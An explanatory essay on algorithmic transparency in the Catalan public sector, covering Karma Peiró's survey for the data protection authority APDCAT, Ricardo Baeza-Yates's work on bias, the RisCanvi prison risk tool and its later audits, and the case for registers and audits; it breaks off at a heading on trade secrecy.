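# Karma Peiró and Ricardo Baeza-Yates on algorithmic transparency in the public sector

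## The two authors and the record of their work

Algorithmic transparency in the public sector means that an administration tells people when it uses an algorithm, what the algorithm is for, what data it takes and how it affects decisions about them. Karma Peiró, a journalist who covers technology and data, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who studies bias in search engines and other systems that learn from data, have both taken part in the debate about it in Catalonia. Peiró wrote the longest chapter of *Intel·ligència artificial* (2020), a report from the Catalan Data Protection Authority (Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades, APDCAT). The chapter surveys more than fifty automated systems, some of them still research projects or trials, and Baeza-Yates was one of the experts she consulted.

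### Automated decisions in public hands

An algorithm is a precise sequence of instructions for carrying out a task. The glossary of APDCAT's report includes the steps for enrolling in a school or applying for a social benefit as examples. It defines an automated decision algorithm (ADA, in the Catalan abbreviation) as one that decides without needing human intervention. Peiró uses the term more loosely in her chapter. She writes that in health care and the courts, the algorithm supports a professional who makes the final decision; in recruitment, it makes an initial selection; and where many people in the same situation apply for a social benefit, the system decides. The wider meaning, a computer procedure that makes or supports decisions about people, fits public administration better because an official who sees a risk score before deciding may well follow it.

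Some of these systems apply rules written in advance, and anyone who can read the rules can explain the result. Others use machine learning. For example, nobody knows a complete rule for recognising spam, so programmers give the program many emails that people have labelled, and it finds the features that go with the label. In deep learning, which uses many layers of artificial neurons, even the programmers struggle to say which features of a case produced its result. Computer scientists call such a system a black box.

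A town council can therefore announce that it uses a scoring system, publish the purpose and list the data, and still be unable to tell an applicant why her score was low. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for such an output. APDCAT describes two ways of getting it. Engineers can build a second model to explain the first model's behaviour, although an explanation that is useful for the system in general may be wrong about a particular case. Or they can choose a simpler algorithm from the start, though this usually reduces accuracy. Peiró also quotes a more demanding idea of transparency, which a council could fail to meet even after publishing a good deal about its software. For the AI researcher Núria Oliver, a system is transparent only when a non-expert can observe it, understand it and know how it works.

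Transparency matters more when a public body uses the algorithm. A customer who dislikes a shop's recommendations can go to another shop, but someone applying for a benefit has only one administration to deal with and needs to know the grounds of a refusal to appeal against it. In *La transparencia algorítmica*, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025), both professors of administrative law in Barcelona, place the issue in a wider argument about democratic control of automated decisions, in which accountability has come to depend mainly on transparency and explainability.

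European data protection law addresses part of the problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in full since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. APDCAT notes that the official guidelines treat this as a prohibition. Otherwise, people would have to invoke the right themselves, and an organisation could automate everything and make exceptions only for those who complained. But the article still allows a scoring system as long as a human takes part in the decision, and it does not specify how closely that human must look. The binding text also entitles people only to relevant information about the system's logic. Explanations of individual decisions are mentioned only in the recitals, the introductory part that guides interpretation. APDCAT suspects that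 legislators did not make them binding because, for some important types of algorithm, nobody had the technical means to provide them.

### Inventories, registers and audits

Anyone can compile an inventory of algorithms in use, and Peiró's chapter is one. She drew on some thirty academic experts, as well as entrepreneurs and other professionals, and warned readers that the collection was far from exhaustive. A journalist's inventory can include things an administration would rather not advertise, but it depends on who agrees to talk.

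An algorithm register is a public list that an administration keeps of its own systems. In Valencia, the transparency law, Law 1/2022, provides a legal basis for one. *La implantación de la transparencia algorítmica*, a report for the Valencian government by Boix Palop, Castellanos Claramunt and colleagues, covers how to put such a register into practice. The administration knows its systems better than any outsider does, and it also writes the register's descriptions of them.

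An audit covers fewer systems in more depth. The operator or an outsider tests each system's data, errors and effects against stated criteria. A bias audit tests whether a system is systematically skewed against some group. *Hacia una gobernanza algorítmica transparente* (Bustelo Gracia, 2025) examines the need for such audits in public governance.

A British case in Peiró's chapter shows the difference between describing a program and checking its results. In the 1980s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of the medical school at St George's Hospital in London, wrote a program to screen the school's roughly 2,500 annual applications, modelling it on how staff had judged earlier ones. Its marks agreed with those of the human assessors in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Four years later the school noticed how little variety there was among the candidates, and the Commission for Racial Equality accused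 it of discrimination. Each year the program had excluded about sixty people because they had non-European surnames or were women. Finding this bias required examining who was rejected. A register entry could have accurately described the program as a tool that screens applicants on the pattern of past assessments without revealing the bias, and comparing the program with the staff would not have helped because the bias came from them.

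### Karma Peiró

According to the biographical note in APDCAT's report, Peiró has specialised in information and communication technologies since 1995 and speaks regularly on data, information transparency and AI ethics. Before the Catalan survey, she had written the chapter on Spain in *Automating Society*, a survey of automated decision-making in the European Union by the non-governmental organisation AlgorithmWatch. She had also written for the news site Nació Digital on Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns.

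By January 2020 Peiró sat on Barcelona City Council's advisory council on transparency, the advisory council of the Barcelona Open Data Initiative and a council for the governance of information and archives. Her survey has the strengths and limits of work by a specialist in access to public information. M. Àngels Barbarà, who directed APDCAT at the time, says in the preamble that the descriptions of the applications deliberately avoid the more technical details of design and use. Readers learn what a system is for and what the people behind it say about it, but an engineer would need more detail to test it.

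### Ricardo Baeza-Yates

Baeza-Yates comes from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that deals with searching large collections of text. His *Detailed Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1989 and a standard textbook, *Modern Information Retrieval*, which he wrote with Berthier Ribeiro-Neto. He joined Barcelona's Universitat Pompeu Fabra as a research professor in December 2004 and has kept a part-time chair there since 2006. For most of his time in the city, though, he worked in industry. He became a vice-president of research at Yahoo in January 2006, started its Barcelona laboratory, later moved to California, and left the company in February 2016. From June 2016 to June 2020 he was chief technology officer of NTENT, a search company, so he was still a technology executive when Peiró interviewed him. From 2021 to early 2025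 he directed research at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI.

Baeza-Yates's work on bias grew out of search. He published an article called "Bias on the Web" in June 2018 and gave a talk with the same title at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center on 4 March 2020. The talk's abstract (Baeza-Yates, 2020) separates bias in the data, such as redundancy and spam, from bias in how people interact with a website. The second kind can reinforce itself, because people tend to click on the top results. If a search engine treats clicks as a sign of quality, it will keep those results at the top, where they attract more clicks, while pages it never displays get none. In a June 2018 interview with the science news service Agencia SINC, he described the same loop from the user's side, with the algorithm skewing a person's opinion and the opinion then affecting the algorithm.

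For Peiró's chapter, Baeza-Yates sorted biases by their source. Statistical bias comes from how people gather or measure data. Cultural bias comes from society, language and upbringing. Cognitive bias comes from the individual, as when someone believes a false news story because it fits what they already think. His example of statistical bias is that police record more crime where they patrol more, which makes a neighbourhood look more dangerous than others whether or not it is. Public administrations should probably worry most about statistical bias, since their records depend on where officials looked as well as what they found.

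Baeza-Yates has also held posts that let him press these concerns on governments. The clearest example is his membership of Spain's advisory council on AI, which his curriculum vitae dates from July 2020 to March 2023. His home page, *Ricardo Baeza-Yates' Personal Web Site*, gives 2019 to 2023. The curriculum vitae is more precise, and if it is right, he joined the council some months after APDCAT's report came out. La Marea's article *Hasta qué punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (September 2021) introduces him as a member, which fits either version. In October 2022 he and Jeanna Matthews were lead authors of a statement on responsible algorithmic systems from the ACM, the international association of computer scientists. He also co-founded OptIA, a non-governmental organisation in Chile that works for algorithmic transparency and inclusion.

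Baeza-Yates's official connection with the Catalan debate is the Observatory of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence of Catalonia (OEIAC), a chair at the University of Girona. Its stated main purpose is to study the ethical, social and legal consequences of the technology. He gave an OEIAC seminar on the biases of the web on 10 May 2021, according to its programme. It is less clear when he joined its advisory board. His curriculum vitae lists the seat as a current activity, and other entries date that version of the document to between March 2023 and early 2025.

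OEIAC's *Functioning*, an undated membership list, lists both Peiró and Baeza-Yates among the board's twenty members. Their shared membership does not imply a partnership. Six other board members are also among the people Peiró thanked in 2020, so the overlap mostly reflects how small the circle of Catalan specialists is.

### Who wrote what

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) published its report in January 2020 and presented it at the Palau Robert in Barcelona on 5 February. The speakers on the programme were Barbarà; Peiró, who presented her research; and Jordi Soria, the authority's coordinator of technology and information security, who spoke on data protection in automated decisions. Baeza-Yates was not on the programme.

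The report has a preamble by Barbarà and five chapters. Peiró signed the second, "ADA en acció", which takes up about a hundred of the 141 pages. It explains how the algorithms work and what can go wrong, and includes the survey itself, interviews on ethics and a reading list. The other four chapters are unsigned and present APDCAT's position, so the formal recommendations to citizens, organisations and supervisory authorities in the fourth chapter are the institution's. Peiró gives her own position at the end of her chapter, where she calls for AI that people can audit and whose decisions they can ask to have explained.

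Baeza-Yates contributed as a source. Peiró quotes him on the types of bias, whether an algorithm can be fair to everybody, and how far research into explainability had progressed. She thanks thirty-seven people in alphabetical order, so his name comes first. The list misspells his company as "NCENT".

The two had written together before the report appeared, and its notes and reading list cite three articles that both signed in 2019. "És possible acabar amb els biaixos dels algorismes?" ("Is it possible to end algorithmic bias?") came out in two parts, the first on Peiró's website in June. "Algoritmo, yo también existo" ("Algorithm, I exist too") followed there in September. The third, published on Medium, is about why artificial intelligence discriminates against women. Peiró's chapter draws on this work, citing the June article alongside Baeza-Yates's classification of biases and the Medium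 article alongside the story of an Amazon recruitment tool that marked down women's CVs. None of the three titles mentions public administration. No report, inventory or set of recommendations under both names has been found, from 2021–2022 or any other year.

Pablo Jiménez Arandia, a journalist who specialises in the social and political impact of technology, wrote *Transparència algorítmica al sector públic*, which the Generalitat, the government of Catalonia, published in January 2023. This book could also be mistaken for a joint work by Peiró and Baeza-Yates, because its title describes almost exactly the subject on which people might expect them to have written together. The author's note in his later report, *Algoritmes i intel·ligència artificial al sector públic* (Jiménez Arandia, 2024), confirms that he wrote it.

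## Peiró's survey of automated decisions in Catalonia

Peiró wrote her survey for people who encounter automated decisions without noticing them. In her chapter for the Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades (APDCAT), she argues that examples are the best way to understand a technology, because readers can picture what the machine would do in a given situation and then weigh the risks. In its press release, APDCAT likewise describes the whole report as an effort to inform the public. Peiró calls her collection a sample. She does not explain how she searched for cases or decided which to include, so the entries are best treated as illustrations.

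### How Peiró collected the cases

Peiró drew most of her material from interviews, which she supplemented with reports, academic papers and press stories. She thanks thirty-seven people by name but lists only two as officials of a Catalan administration: Lluís Torrens, director of social innovation in Barcelona City Council's social rights department, and Marga Bonmatí, director of the Open Administration Consortium (AOC), which provides digital services to public bodies. Most of the others she names worked at universities, research centres or companies. Fourteen of the experts gave longer interviews on ethics. Unnamed staff of the Catalan employment service also helped.

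A few informants supplied many of the cases. Jordi Vitrià, a computer scientist at the University of Barcelona, is the main source for seven entries, which range from a camera that patients swallow to a website selling wedding services. Meritxell Bassolas, who handles technology transfer at the Computer Vision Centre of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, accounts for six more. This is a sensible way for a journalist to find cases that someone can explain well, but the survey therefore partly reflects which research groups she could reach.

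Peiró also took a broad view of what counted as an example. APDCAT's introduction uses "artificial intelligence" and "automated decision algorithm" interchangeably, and its definition requires only that the algorithm analyse the current situation and decide on that basis. Some entries do not meet even this definition. Peiró acknowledges that certain computer vision programs only count or estimate things. One entry is about the theft of biometric data, another is about an audit that Barcelona had commissioned, and a third is about a system that the University of Barcelona had helped build to price vehicle inspections in France.

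### Fifty-eight entries in ten fields

The survey has 58 headed entries. Peiró does not label them as public or private, or as deployed or experimental, so the sorting below relies on her wording of each entry.

| Field | Entries | Described as in use in a public service | Examples of public-sector pilots, research or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 11 | Detection of exaggerated pain; analysis of patient flows between hospitals; extraction of data from clinical records | Camera capsule for the intestines; dosing after kidney transplants; early detection of cirrhosis |
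| Justice | 4 | RisCanvi (adult prisoners); SAVRY (young offenders) | Guide to likely outcomes in extradition cases |
| Education | 6 | None clearly public | Forming groups in class; marking by fellow pupils |
| Banking | 7 | None | None |
| Commerce | 7 | None | None |
| Social services | 7 | Suggestions for social workers in Barcelona | Gavius, a virtual assistant for social benefits |
| Work | 5 | Scoring of applications for training grants | Estimate of a jobseeker's prospects |
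| Cybersecurity | 3 | None | None |
| Communication | 3 | None | None |
| Computer vision | 5 | Facial analysis in court cases | None |

By this count, only eight of the 58 entries describe a system already in use in a Catalan public service. A few more are hard to classify. UBinding, a programme for children with reading difficulties, was running in about seventy schools, but Peiró does not say how many were public. Another program estimates the risk that a patient will return to hospital within thirty days, but she names no hospital that uses it.

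Several health entries described ideas or projects at an early stage. The kidney transplant project had not started, and the entry on emergency departments is only a hypothetical question about what would happen if an algorithm requested beds as soon as patients arrived. Peiró judged overall that companies were well advanced and public administration still had a long way to go. She may well be right, but she had more sources in companies and research centres than in government offices, and that alone could have produced the same mix of cases.

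### Automated decisions and decision support

Peiró introduces the distinction by recalling that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil once asked her in Barcelona whether she could decide if a child was about to suffer abuse at home. O'Neil was describing Aura, an American algorithm meant to identify such children in advance, which never got beyond a trial. When Peiró asked how a machine could know for certain, O'Neil answered that it could not. Peiró writes that Catalonia had not gone that far. Her experts all told her that fully automated decisions were confined to fields where nobody's life was at risk. In other fields, a professional made the final decision.

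The AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras gave Peiró the best argument for keeping a professional involved. He said that doctors and algorithms detect different things, so they make fewer mistakes together. For mammograms, he cited error rates of 5 or 6 per cent for the best doctor, 6 or 7 per cent for the algorithm and 0.5 per cent for the two combined. Peiró does not name the studies behind these figures. The combined rate could be that low only if the doctor and the algorithm rarely made the same mistake and someone settled nearly every disagreement correctly.

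He also explained that recruitment is different because an employer with a thousand CVs lets the algorithm choose some and reads only those. The employer can call this decision support, since a person makes the appointment, but the algorithm alone rejects the other candidates, whose CVs no person reads.

It is useful to ask whether a human reviews the cases that go badly for the person concerned, but readers cannot always tell from Peiró's text. She gives social benefits as an example of an area where the system decides, yet none of her social services entries describes a program that grants or refuses benefits by itself. The survey's closest example of a fully automated public decision is a system that scores training providers.

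### Four public cases

That system belongs to the Catalan employment service, which funds courses for workers and unemployed people. Three or four hundred organisations compete for sums of up to 50 million euros. Staff used to enter each application by hand and assess it against criteria set in advance, which took months. Since 2014 a program has applied the criteria in a few hours. It follows a sequence of logical rules and uses no machine learning, so the service should be able to explain any score. Peiró does not list the criteria or say whether an official checks the ranking before the service awards the money.

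The social services case in Barcelona involves machine learning. The city had forty social services centres, more than seven hundred professionals and around fifty thousand first visits a year. After each interview, a social worker recorded the person's request, the problem and the service or aid the city offered. The council's team fed 300,000 of these records into a program, which learned to suggest services for new cases. Three centres were using it, and the professional made the final choice.

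Torrens told Peiró that the program's recommendations were more accurate than the professionals', because seven hundred people will not all allocate resources the same way. This sounds more like consistency than accuracy. Peiró reports in the next entry that the city had never evaluated whether its social aid worked for the families who received it, although a two-year trial with 950 families, B-Mincome, was just ending. Without such an evaluation, the program could learn what social workers usually offered, but not what helped. It could also learn their prejudices, as the admissions program at St George's had done. Torrens saw this risk and had commissioned an outside firm to look for bias by origin, sex or age. In the chapter, Peiró gives no results from that audit and does not say whether people seeking help knew that a program was involved.

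The entry on exaggerated pain concerns injured workers who apply for sick leave. Insurers test their joints on machines, but the tests do not always show how much pain the workers are in. The University of Barcelona built a model from years of past tests and diagnoses to detect people who exaggerate their pain. Vitrià said that patients often turned out to be right, but not always. According to Peiró, Social Security refuses the leave when the model detects exaggeration. The system was used in Barcelona and then in Seville. She gives no error rate and does not say whether a doctor reviews the result, although a mistake would send an injured person back to work.

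The clearest case of public oversight in education concerns a secondary school in Badalona. For seven years, the school used facial recognition to register pupils as they arrived, and texted the parents of anyone the system did not register. Most families approved, but APDCAT opened an investigation and the school removed the cameras. Mònica Vilasau, a law professor whom Peiró quotes, explained that parental consent was not enough because the school also had to assess the effects of using children's biometric data and consider alternatives.

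### Prevalence, accuracy and harm

The survey is good evidence that a range of systems existed or were being developed by the start of 2020. It records how their designers justified them at the time. Readers who had never heard of the Barcelona program learned which records it used and which official to ask about it. Technical documentation would have been more precise, but few members of the public would have read it.

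The survey cannot show how common such systems were, because Peiró started from people who already worked with the technology. Estimating prevalence would require sampling from a list of public bodies and getting answers from those that used no algorithms as well as those that did. The eight systems she found in use are a minimum, and even that figure depends on her informants being right.

The performance figures have a similar weakness, because they come mostly from the people behind the projects. UBinding's promoters said it improved reading fluency in 90 per cent of pupils. Carles Sierra, director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, reported that letting an algorithm form groups in class raised performance by 25 to 30 per cent. The results may be real, but readers cannot confirm them from the chapter, because neither entry gives the number of pupils tested or explains what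 they were compared with.

The most worrying example is the facial analysis in the table. Bassolas told Peiró that the Catalan justice system used it in child custody cases to judge from tiny facial expressions whether a person was lying. When Peiró asked whether the algorithm could fail, Bassolas shook her head and said the technique had been used and refined for about ten years. No lie detector is infallible, and a parent could lose a child because of a false reading. Peiró does not challenge Bassolas's answer, name a court or cite a validation study.

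Harm is even harder to find with this method, because Peiró did not interview people who lost a benefit or stayed in prison. The closest the survey comes to a user's account is a quote, taken from a television report, from a mother at the Badalona school who liked the system. RisCanvi is the best case for seeing what the survey missed, because journalists and auditors later re-examined it.

### RisCanvi in the 2020 report

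RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The Catalan justice department commissioned it from a research group on violence at the University of Barcelona and introduced it in every Catalan prison in 2009. Peiró's account relies on Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led that group. He told her that the tool combined 43 variables and also tracked violent behaviour in prison, including self-harm. By the time he spoke to her, it had assessed about twenty thousand prisoners.

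Pueyo gave the example of a prisoner who asks for leave to visit his family. If the program finds a high probability of an offence, it shows the prison professional a red signal. The prisoner still goes out, Pueyo said, but with daily monitoring, an electronic bracelet or contact with a relative. A treatment board must validate every result. It can keep, raise or lower the risk level, but must justify any change with evidence.

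This makes RisCanvi decision support in Peiró's terms. The rule about changes is reasonable, since it discourages officials from overriding the tool on a hunch. It also makes agreeing with the tool easier, because the board needs no special justification for leaving the level alone. Peiró does not give the share of results the board changes, which would help show how much independent judgement it adds.

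She wrote that no research had so far shown bias that harmed prisoners. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Pompeu Fabra University who had studied such tools, told her that they worked fairly well. In its own chapter, APDCAT argued that risk assessments before these tools were very imprecise and depended heavily on the individual psychologist or social worker. It added that the factors RisCanvi considered were public, which discouraged the use of obviously discriminatory ones such as skin colour or country of origin. Even so, APDCAT considered the effect on prisoners serious enough to give them the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the result.

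### Later scrutiny of RisCanvi

In November 2021, Planas Bou (2021) gave a fuller account in the newspaper *El Periódico*. *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir a qué presos concede* reported that staff interviewed prisoners every six months and that the algorithm used their answers to rate the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. All 7,873 people then in Catalan prisons went through a ten-question version, and those with a high risk went on to the 43-question one. Up to 750 professionals used the program daily, and the results informed decisions on leave, parole and transfers. The Generalitat counted 37,897 people assessed since 2009, nearly twice Pueyo's figure. Catalan prisons held fewer than eight thousand people at a time, so growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and one of the counts was probably old or defined differently.

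The article also gave error rates from a 2014 official report, the only public data on the tool's performance. Of prisoners rated low risk, 4.6 per cent reoffended. Of those who did not reoffend, 42.7 per cent had been rated medium or high risk. Planas Bou adds that the tool was right in 77.15 per cent of medium and high-risk cases and 52.26 per cent of low-risk ones, but this cannot be correct as worded. If only 4.6 per cent of the low-risk group reoffended, the low rating was right about 95 per cent of the time.

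The 77.15 per cent is more likely to be the share of actual reoffenders whom the tool had rated medium or high. On that reading, about 108 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. The tool would have flagged 83 of them, along with 381 people who did not reoffend, so fewer than one in five of the flagged prisoners would have reoffended. Prison staff may accept that many false alarms if the result is an extra phone call to a relative, but the error rate is much harder to defend if the result is a longer time in prison.

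Gemma Galdón, the founder of Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, told Planas Bou she feared that RisCanvi could overestimate how dangerous disadvantaged prisoners were and so help to keep them in prison. The factors included a lack of money, work or family support, as well as education and problems in childhood. Nationality was always assessed too, which is hard to reconcile with APDCAT's confidence that publicity would keep out factors like country of origin. The weights given to the factors were not known. Mireia Balaguer, a criminal lawyer, said this made a result very difficult to challenge, but she considered RisCanvi a good guide for prevention and noted that judges gave reasons for their decisions on leave.

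Castillo had become more guarded by this time. His team had still found no sign of bias, and he thought the tool worked well, but he worried that nobody monitored it every year or studied its social effects. No independent body had audited it. The 2014 report did not break its results down by nationality, migrant origin or sex, so nobody could use it to check whether the tool's errors affected some groups more than others. Peiró's statement that no research had shown harmful bias was therefore less reassuring than it sounded.

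Jordi Camps, head of the Generalitat's rehabilitation service, replied that human review allowed staff to correct any cultural or ethnic bias in the predictions, and that the data helped them lower each prisoner's risks. Figures on how often staff made such corrections, and for whom, would make the first claim more convincing. Planas Bou reports that reoffending fell from 40.3 per cent in 2008 to 30.2 per cent in 2014, but this comparison cannot separate RisCanvi's effect from that of everything else that changed in those years.

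The dispute also showed that calling a tool "support" can affect how the law treats it. Alejandro Huergo, a professor of administrative law, told Planas Bou that because RisCanvi did not make the final decision, its use was unregulated and in legal terms it might as well not exist. APDCAT had taken almost the opposite position in 2020, when it said that prisoners could contest the result. Huergo thought the tool was more objective than an official's judgment, but he objected that the lack of rules left prisoners with fewer safeguards.

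Later audits included Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an 87-page report dated 9 January and held in the justice department's repository. It describes an algorithm based on weighted sums and logistic regression. A weighted sum multiplies each factor by a number that reflects its importance and adds up the results. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for estimating a probability from such factors. Both are easier to interpret than deep learning, so the secrecy about weights in 2021 reflected a lack of disclosure more than technical difficulty. Dribia Data Research analysed the estimates for five risks: violence against oneself, violence inside the prison, breaking the terms of a sentence, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. It proposed improvements to both the algorithm and its transparency.

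Galdón's organisation, Eticas, carried out a separate audit with the human rights group Irídia. *Automating (In)Justice* describes it as Europe's first adversarial audit of an AI system in criminal justice, meaning that the auditors tried to reconstruct the tool's behaviour from the outside. Galdón had criticised RisCanvi well before the audit, which is a reason to read it alongside Dribia's. The justice department had not replied to questions when Euronews (2024) published its coverage of the audit in August.

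A simpler problem is that many prisoners had no valid score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, or 79 per cent, had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet done one or because its six months had run out. In many of these cases, the official procedure that Peiró and Planas Bou described was evidently not followed. In February 2025 the Generalitat was planning to update the algorithm that year to refine its predictions. It is unclear whether the new version is now in use.

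## The case for disclosure and audits

RisCanvi had been in use for about fifteen years when the two audits of it came out in 2024. The report that APDCAT published in January 2020 contained good arguments for outside checks on such systems, but most of them came from the experts Peiró interviewed. APDCAT's own final recommendations were milder and did not include a public register of algorithms or compulsory independent audits. In the closing pages, Peiró calls for AI that people can audit, but does not mention a register either.

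### Peiró and her interviewees

Peiró reports that all her experts wanted algorithms' decisions to be explainable and people to be able to question the reasoning behind them. They disagreed about much else. Petia Radeva, who works on computer vision at the University of Barcelona, complained that European data protection law obstructed medical researchers, while she knew of no multinational it had put out of business for misusing data. Elisabet Golobardes, a professor of AI at Ramon Llull University, said she would trust a machine with defined criteria over the unexplained decisions of many world leaders.

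Several interviewees wanted an independent body to check algorithms. López de Mántaras proposed that the Generalitat certify whether an algorithm was biased, much as public bodies check food and medicines. He said that someone refused a benefit would not get the code, but that a neutral body should be able to judge whether the algorithm was fair, and that Catalonia had no such body. Carles Ramió, a political scientist at Pompeu Fabra University, wanted the administration to validate the algorithms it used, with philosophers and sociologists alongside the engineers.

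Castillo gave the best reason for audits. A journalist who does not appear in a LinkedIn search for journalists in Barcelona cannot tell from her own absence whether the search engine is biased against women. To find out, somebody has to study many cases at once. He suggested that APDCAT or a similar institution might help, and pointed out that European law lets associations file complaints, so journalists could pool their data. A right to an explanation helps people who already suspect that something is wrong, whereas an audit can also find harm that nobody has noticed.

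Karina Gibert, a researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, wanted audits for the narrower purpose of establishing, after a malfunction, whether the fault lay in the description of the problem, the design, the programming or a later deterioration of the system. Because a different person would be responsible in each case, an audit would help settle disputes over blame, though only after the damage had occurred.

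In her own section on unresolved dilemmas, Peiró cites Núria Oliver on why so much technology remains opaque. Companies protect their intellectual property, citizens lack the technical knowledge to follow explanations, administrations give transparency little priority despite their election promises, and the reasons for deep learning's results are hidden. A disclosure law could overcome a company's secrecy or an administration's indifference, but it would not make a neural network easier to interpret. Peiró does not say who would carry out or pay for the audits she calls for.

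### APDCAT's analysis and recommendations

APDCAT works from the General Data Protection Regulation and discusses bias under the principle of fairness, which requires organisations to use data in ways people can foresee and without unjustified harm to them. The authority thinks bias usually comes from ignorance and carelessness. Designers often have the majority in mind, so the algorithm may be accurate for most people but poor for a minority. If the minority is small, errors affecting it barely change the overall figures and can go unnoticed.

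Leaving out sex or race does not solve the problem. APDCAT gives the example of a city where nationality varies by district, so a person's address can stand in for it. This weakens a test that López de Mántaras suggested to Peiró, removing race from the data to see whether the decision changes. A change would show that the algorithm had relied on race, but an unchanged decision could still depend on a proxy such as address. Auditors also cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and the regulation restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin and religion.

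APDCAT advises organisations to assess how their algorithms affect people, to consider less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal, and to check both the training data and the results for discrimination. It also advises against fully automating decisions with important consequences. For transparency, it recommends algorithms that are open to external review and, where feasible, explainable ones instead of black boxes. It also recommends giving clear information about the basics of how an algorithm works.

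An organisation could follow all of this without an outsider ever testing its system, because being open to review does not mean that anyone has to review it. Checking results for discrimination is a form of internal audit, but APDCAT does not ask organisations to publish what they find. APDCAT is probably cautious because its job is to enforce data protection law, not to set general policy on public transparency.

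APDCAT advises individuals to learn their rights and think critically before consenting to the use of their data. This advice is less useful to people who depend on public services. A gym member, in APDCAT's example, may decide that handing over a fingerprint to get in is disproportionate, but someone who needs a benefit has no such choice. APDCAT also expects supervisory authorities to receive more complaints and admits that they may need outside experts to judge whether a system discriminates.

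### Baeza-Yates on bias and the limits of automation

Baeza-Yates told Peiró that the technological revolution needed ethics, but he did not want regulation strict enough to stop development. He favoured some rules and a few minimum ethical standards, including explainable AI. When Peiró asked why we let biased algorithms make decisions, Baeza-Yates asked why we let humans make them, since humans also get things wrong. He thought automation was most helpful where bias has little influence, as in air traffic control, because tired and tense people are more dangerous there than trained machines.

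He did not expect to remove bias altogether. In 2021 he told La Marea that unbiased algorithms were possible in theory, but that many things got in the way in practice.

*Can AI create a more just world?*, an article in CCCB Lab, the online magazine of Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, makes much the same case, including the example of air traffic controllers. It distinguishes bias in the data, bias that the algorithm adds, and bias that arises when users interact with the system. In a benefits office, the first could come from old records of who received help, the second from a threshold a designer chose, and the third from officials who stop reading a file carefully once they see a low score.

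Peiró and Baeza-Yates add that algorithms can be fairer than people because they always reach the same decision from the same data. Human decisions are noisier, and a judge's mood may matter even more than the judge's prejudices. Consistency is an advantage, but the article's opening example shows its limits. In August 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had estimated for pupils who had missed classes. The algorithm took account of each school's results over the previous three years and lowered 40 per cent of the teachers' grades. Strong pupils at schools with poor records lost university places because the algorithm, though consistent, judged them by other pupils' results.

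Padilla, another of La Marea's interviewees, objected that people cannot argue with a decision that comes without reasons. If a judge gives a sexist reason for a verdict, others can at least challenge that reason. Baeza-Yates disagreed with Padilla on some points, but his demand for explainable AI partly addresses this objection.

Baeza-Yates's air traffic example suggests caution about automating decisions where bias matters, which include most decisions about benefits or prisoners. The clearest conditions for automating such decisions appear in ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022). He and Jeanna Matthews were its lead authors, but ACM credits the text to its US and European technology policy committees, so it is safer to treat it as a position he helped draft than as his personal view.

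The first of the statement's nine principles is legitimacy and competency. It requires that the people who build a system have expertise in the field where it will operate, and that its intended use have a scientific basis. By that standard, some systems should not be used, however openly an administration describes them. The facial lie detection that Peiró found in child custody cases would have needed good validation studies before any court relied on it.

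### Transparency, explainability and auditability

ACM treats transparency, explainability and auditability as separate requirements. For transparency, developers should document how they chose their data, variables and models, and how they looked for bias. Explainability concerns the reasons for particular decisions, while interpretability concerns the general procedure the algorithm follows. For auditability, managers should keep records of data, models and decisions so that others can reproduce the results when they suspect harm. ACM also holds organisations accountable for their algorithms' decisions even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. Otherwise, an administration could avoid responsibility by buying a system that nobody understands.

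CCCB Lab presents auditing more as a fallback for when there is not enough transparency. But an audit may be necessary even when an administration is quite open. Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses a benefit to some of the 1,000 people entitled to it.

| Invented example | Eligible applicants | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Group B | 200 | 40 | 20% |
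| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

A register entry could correctly state the system's purpose, its data, the official in charge and the 12 per cent overall error rate. Readers would still not learn that eligible people in group B are twice as likely to be refused. They make up a fifth of the applicants and a third of the wrongful refusals.

The overall error rate can improve while the inequality gets worse. If engineers halve the errors in group A to 40, the overall rate falls to 8 per cent, but group B's rate is still 20 per cent, which is now four times group A's.

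To find the gap, an auditor has to know each applicant's group and who was entitled to the benefit. Someone must re-examine files to establish this, and a small sample may not be enough. In a sample of 100 eligible applicants with the same proportions, the auditor would expect about 8 wrongful refusals out of 80 in group A and 4 out of 20 in group B, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With the full thousand, chance becomes a very unlikely explanation.

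Reading the code might not help either. Suppose the system checks incomes against a database that is often out of date for people who change jobs, and that people in group B change jobs more often. The program could apply every rule correctly and still refuse the wrong people. The audit would reveal the pattern, but not why a particular woman was refused. She needs an explanation, for example that the database still listed the salary from a job she had left.

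An auditor also has to decide what counts as fair. Equal error rates are a reasonable standard for this example, but other cases are harder. CCCB Lab observes that we often know which way to correct a bias but not how far, since some professions may have no obviously right balance of men and women.

The same question arises with FA\*IR, a ranking algorithm that Baeza-Yates developed with five co-authors and that Castillo described to Peiró. Its user can require, for example, that women make up at least 20 or 40 per cent of the people in a list of search results. The algorithm can enforce either figure, but someone has to choose it and defend the choice.

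### Trade secrecy and the Civio ruling

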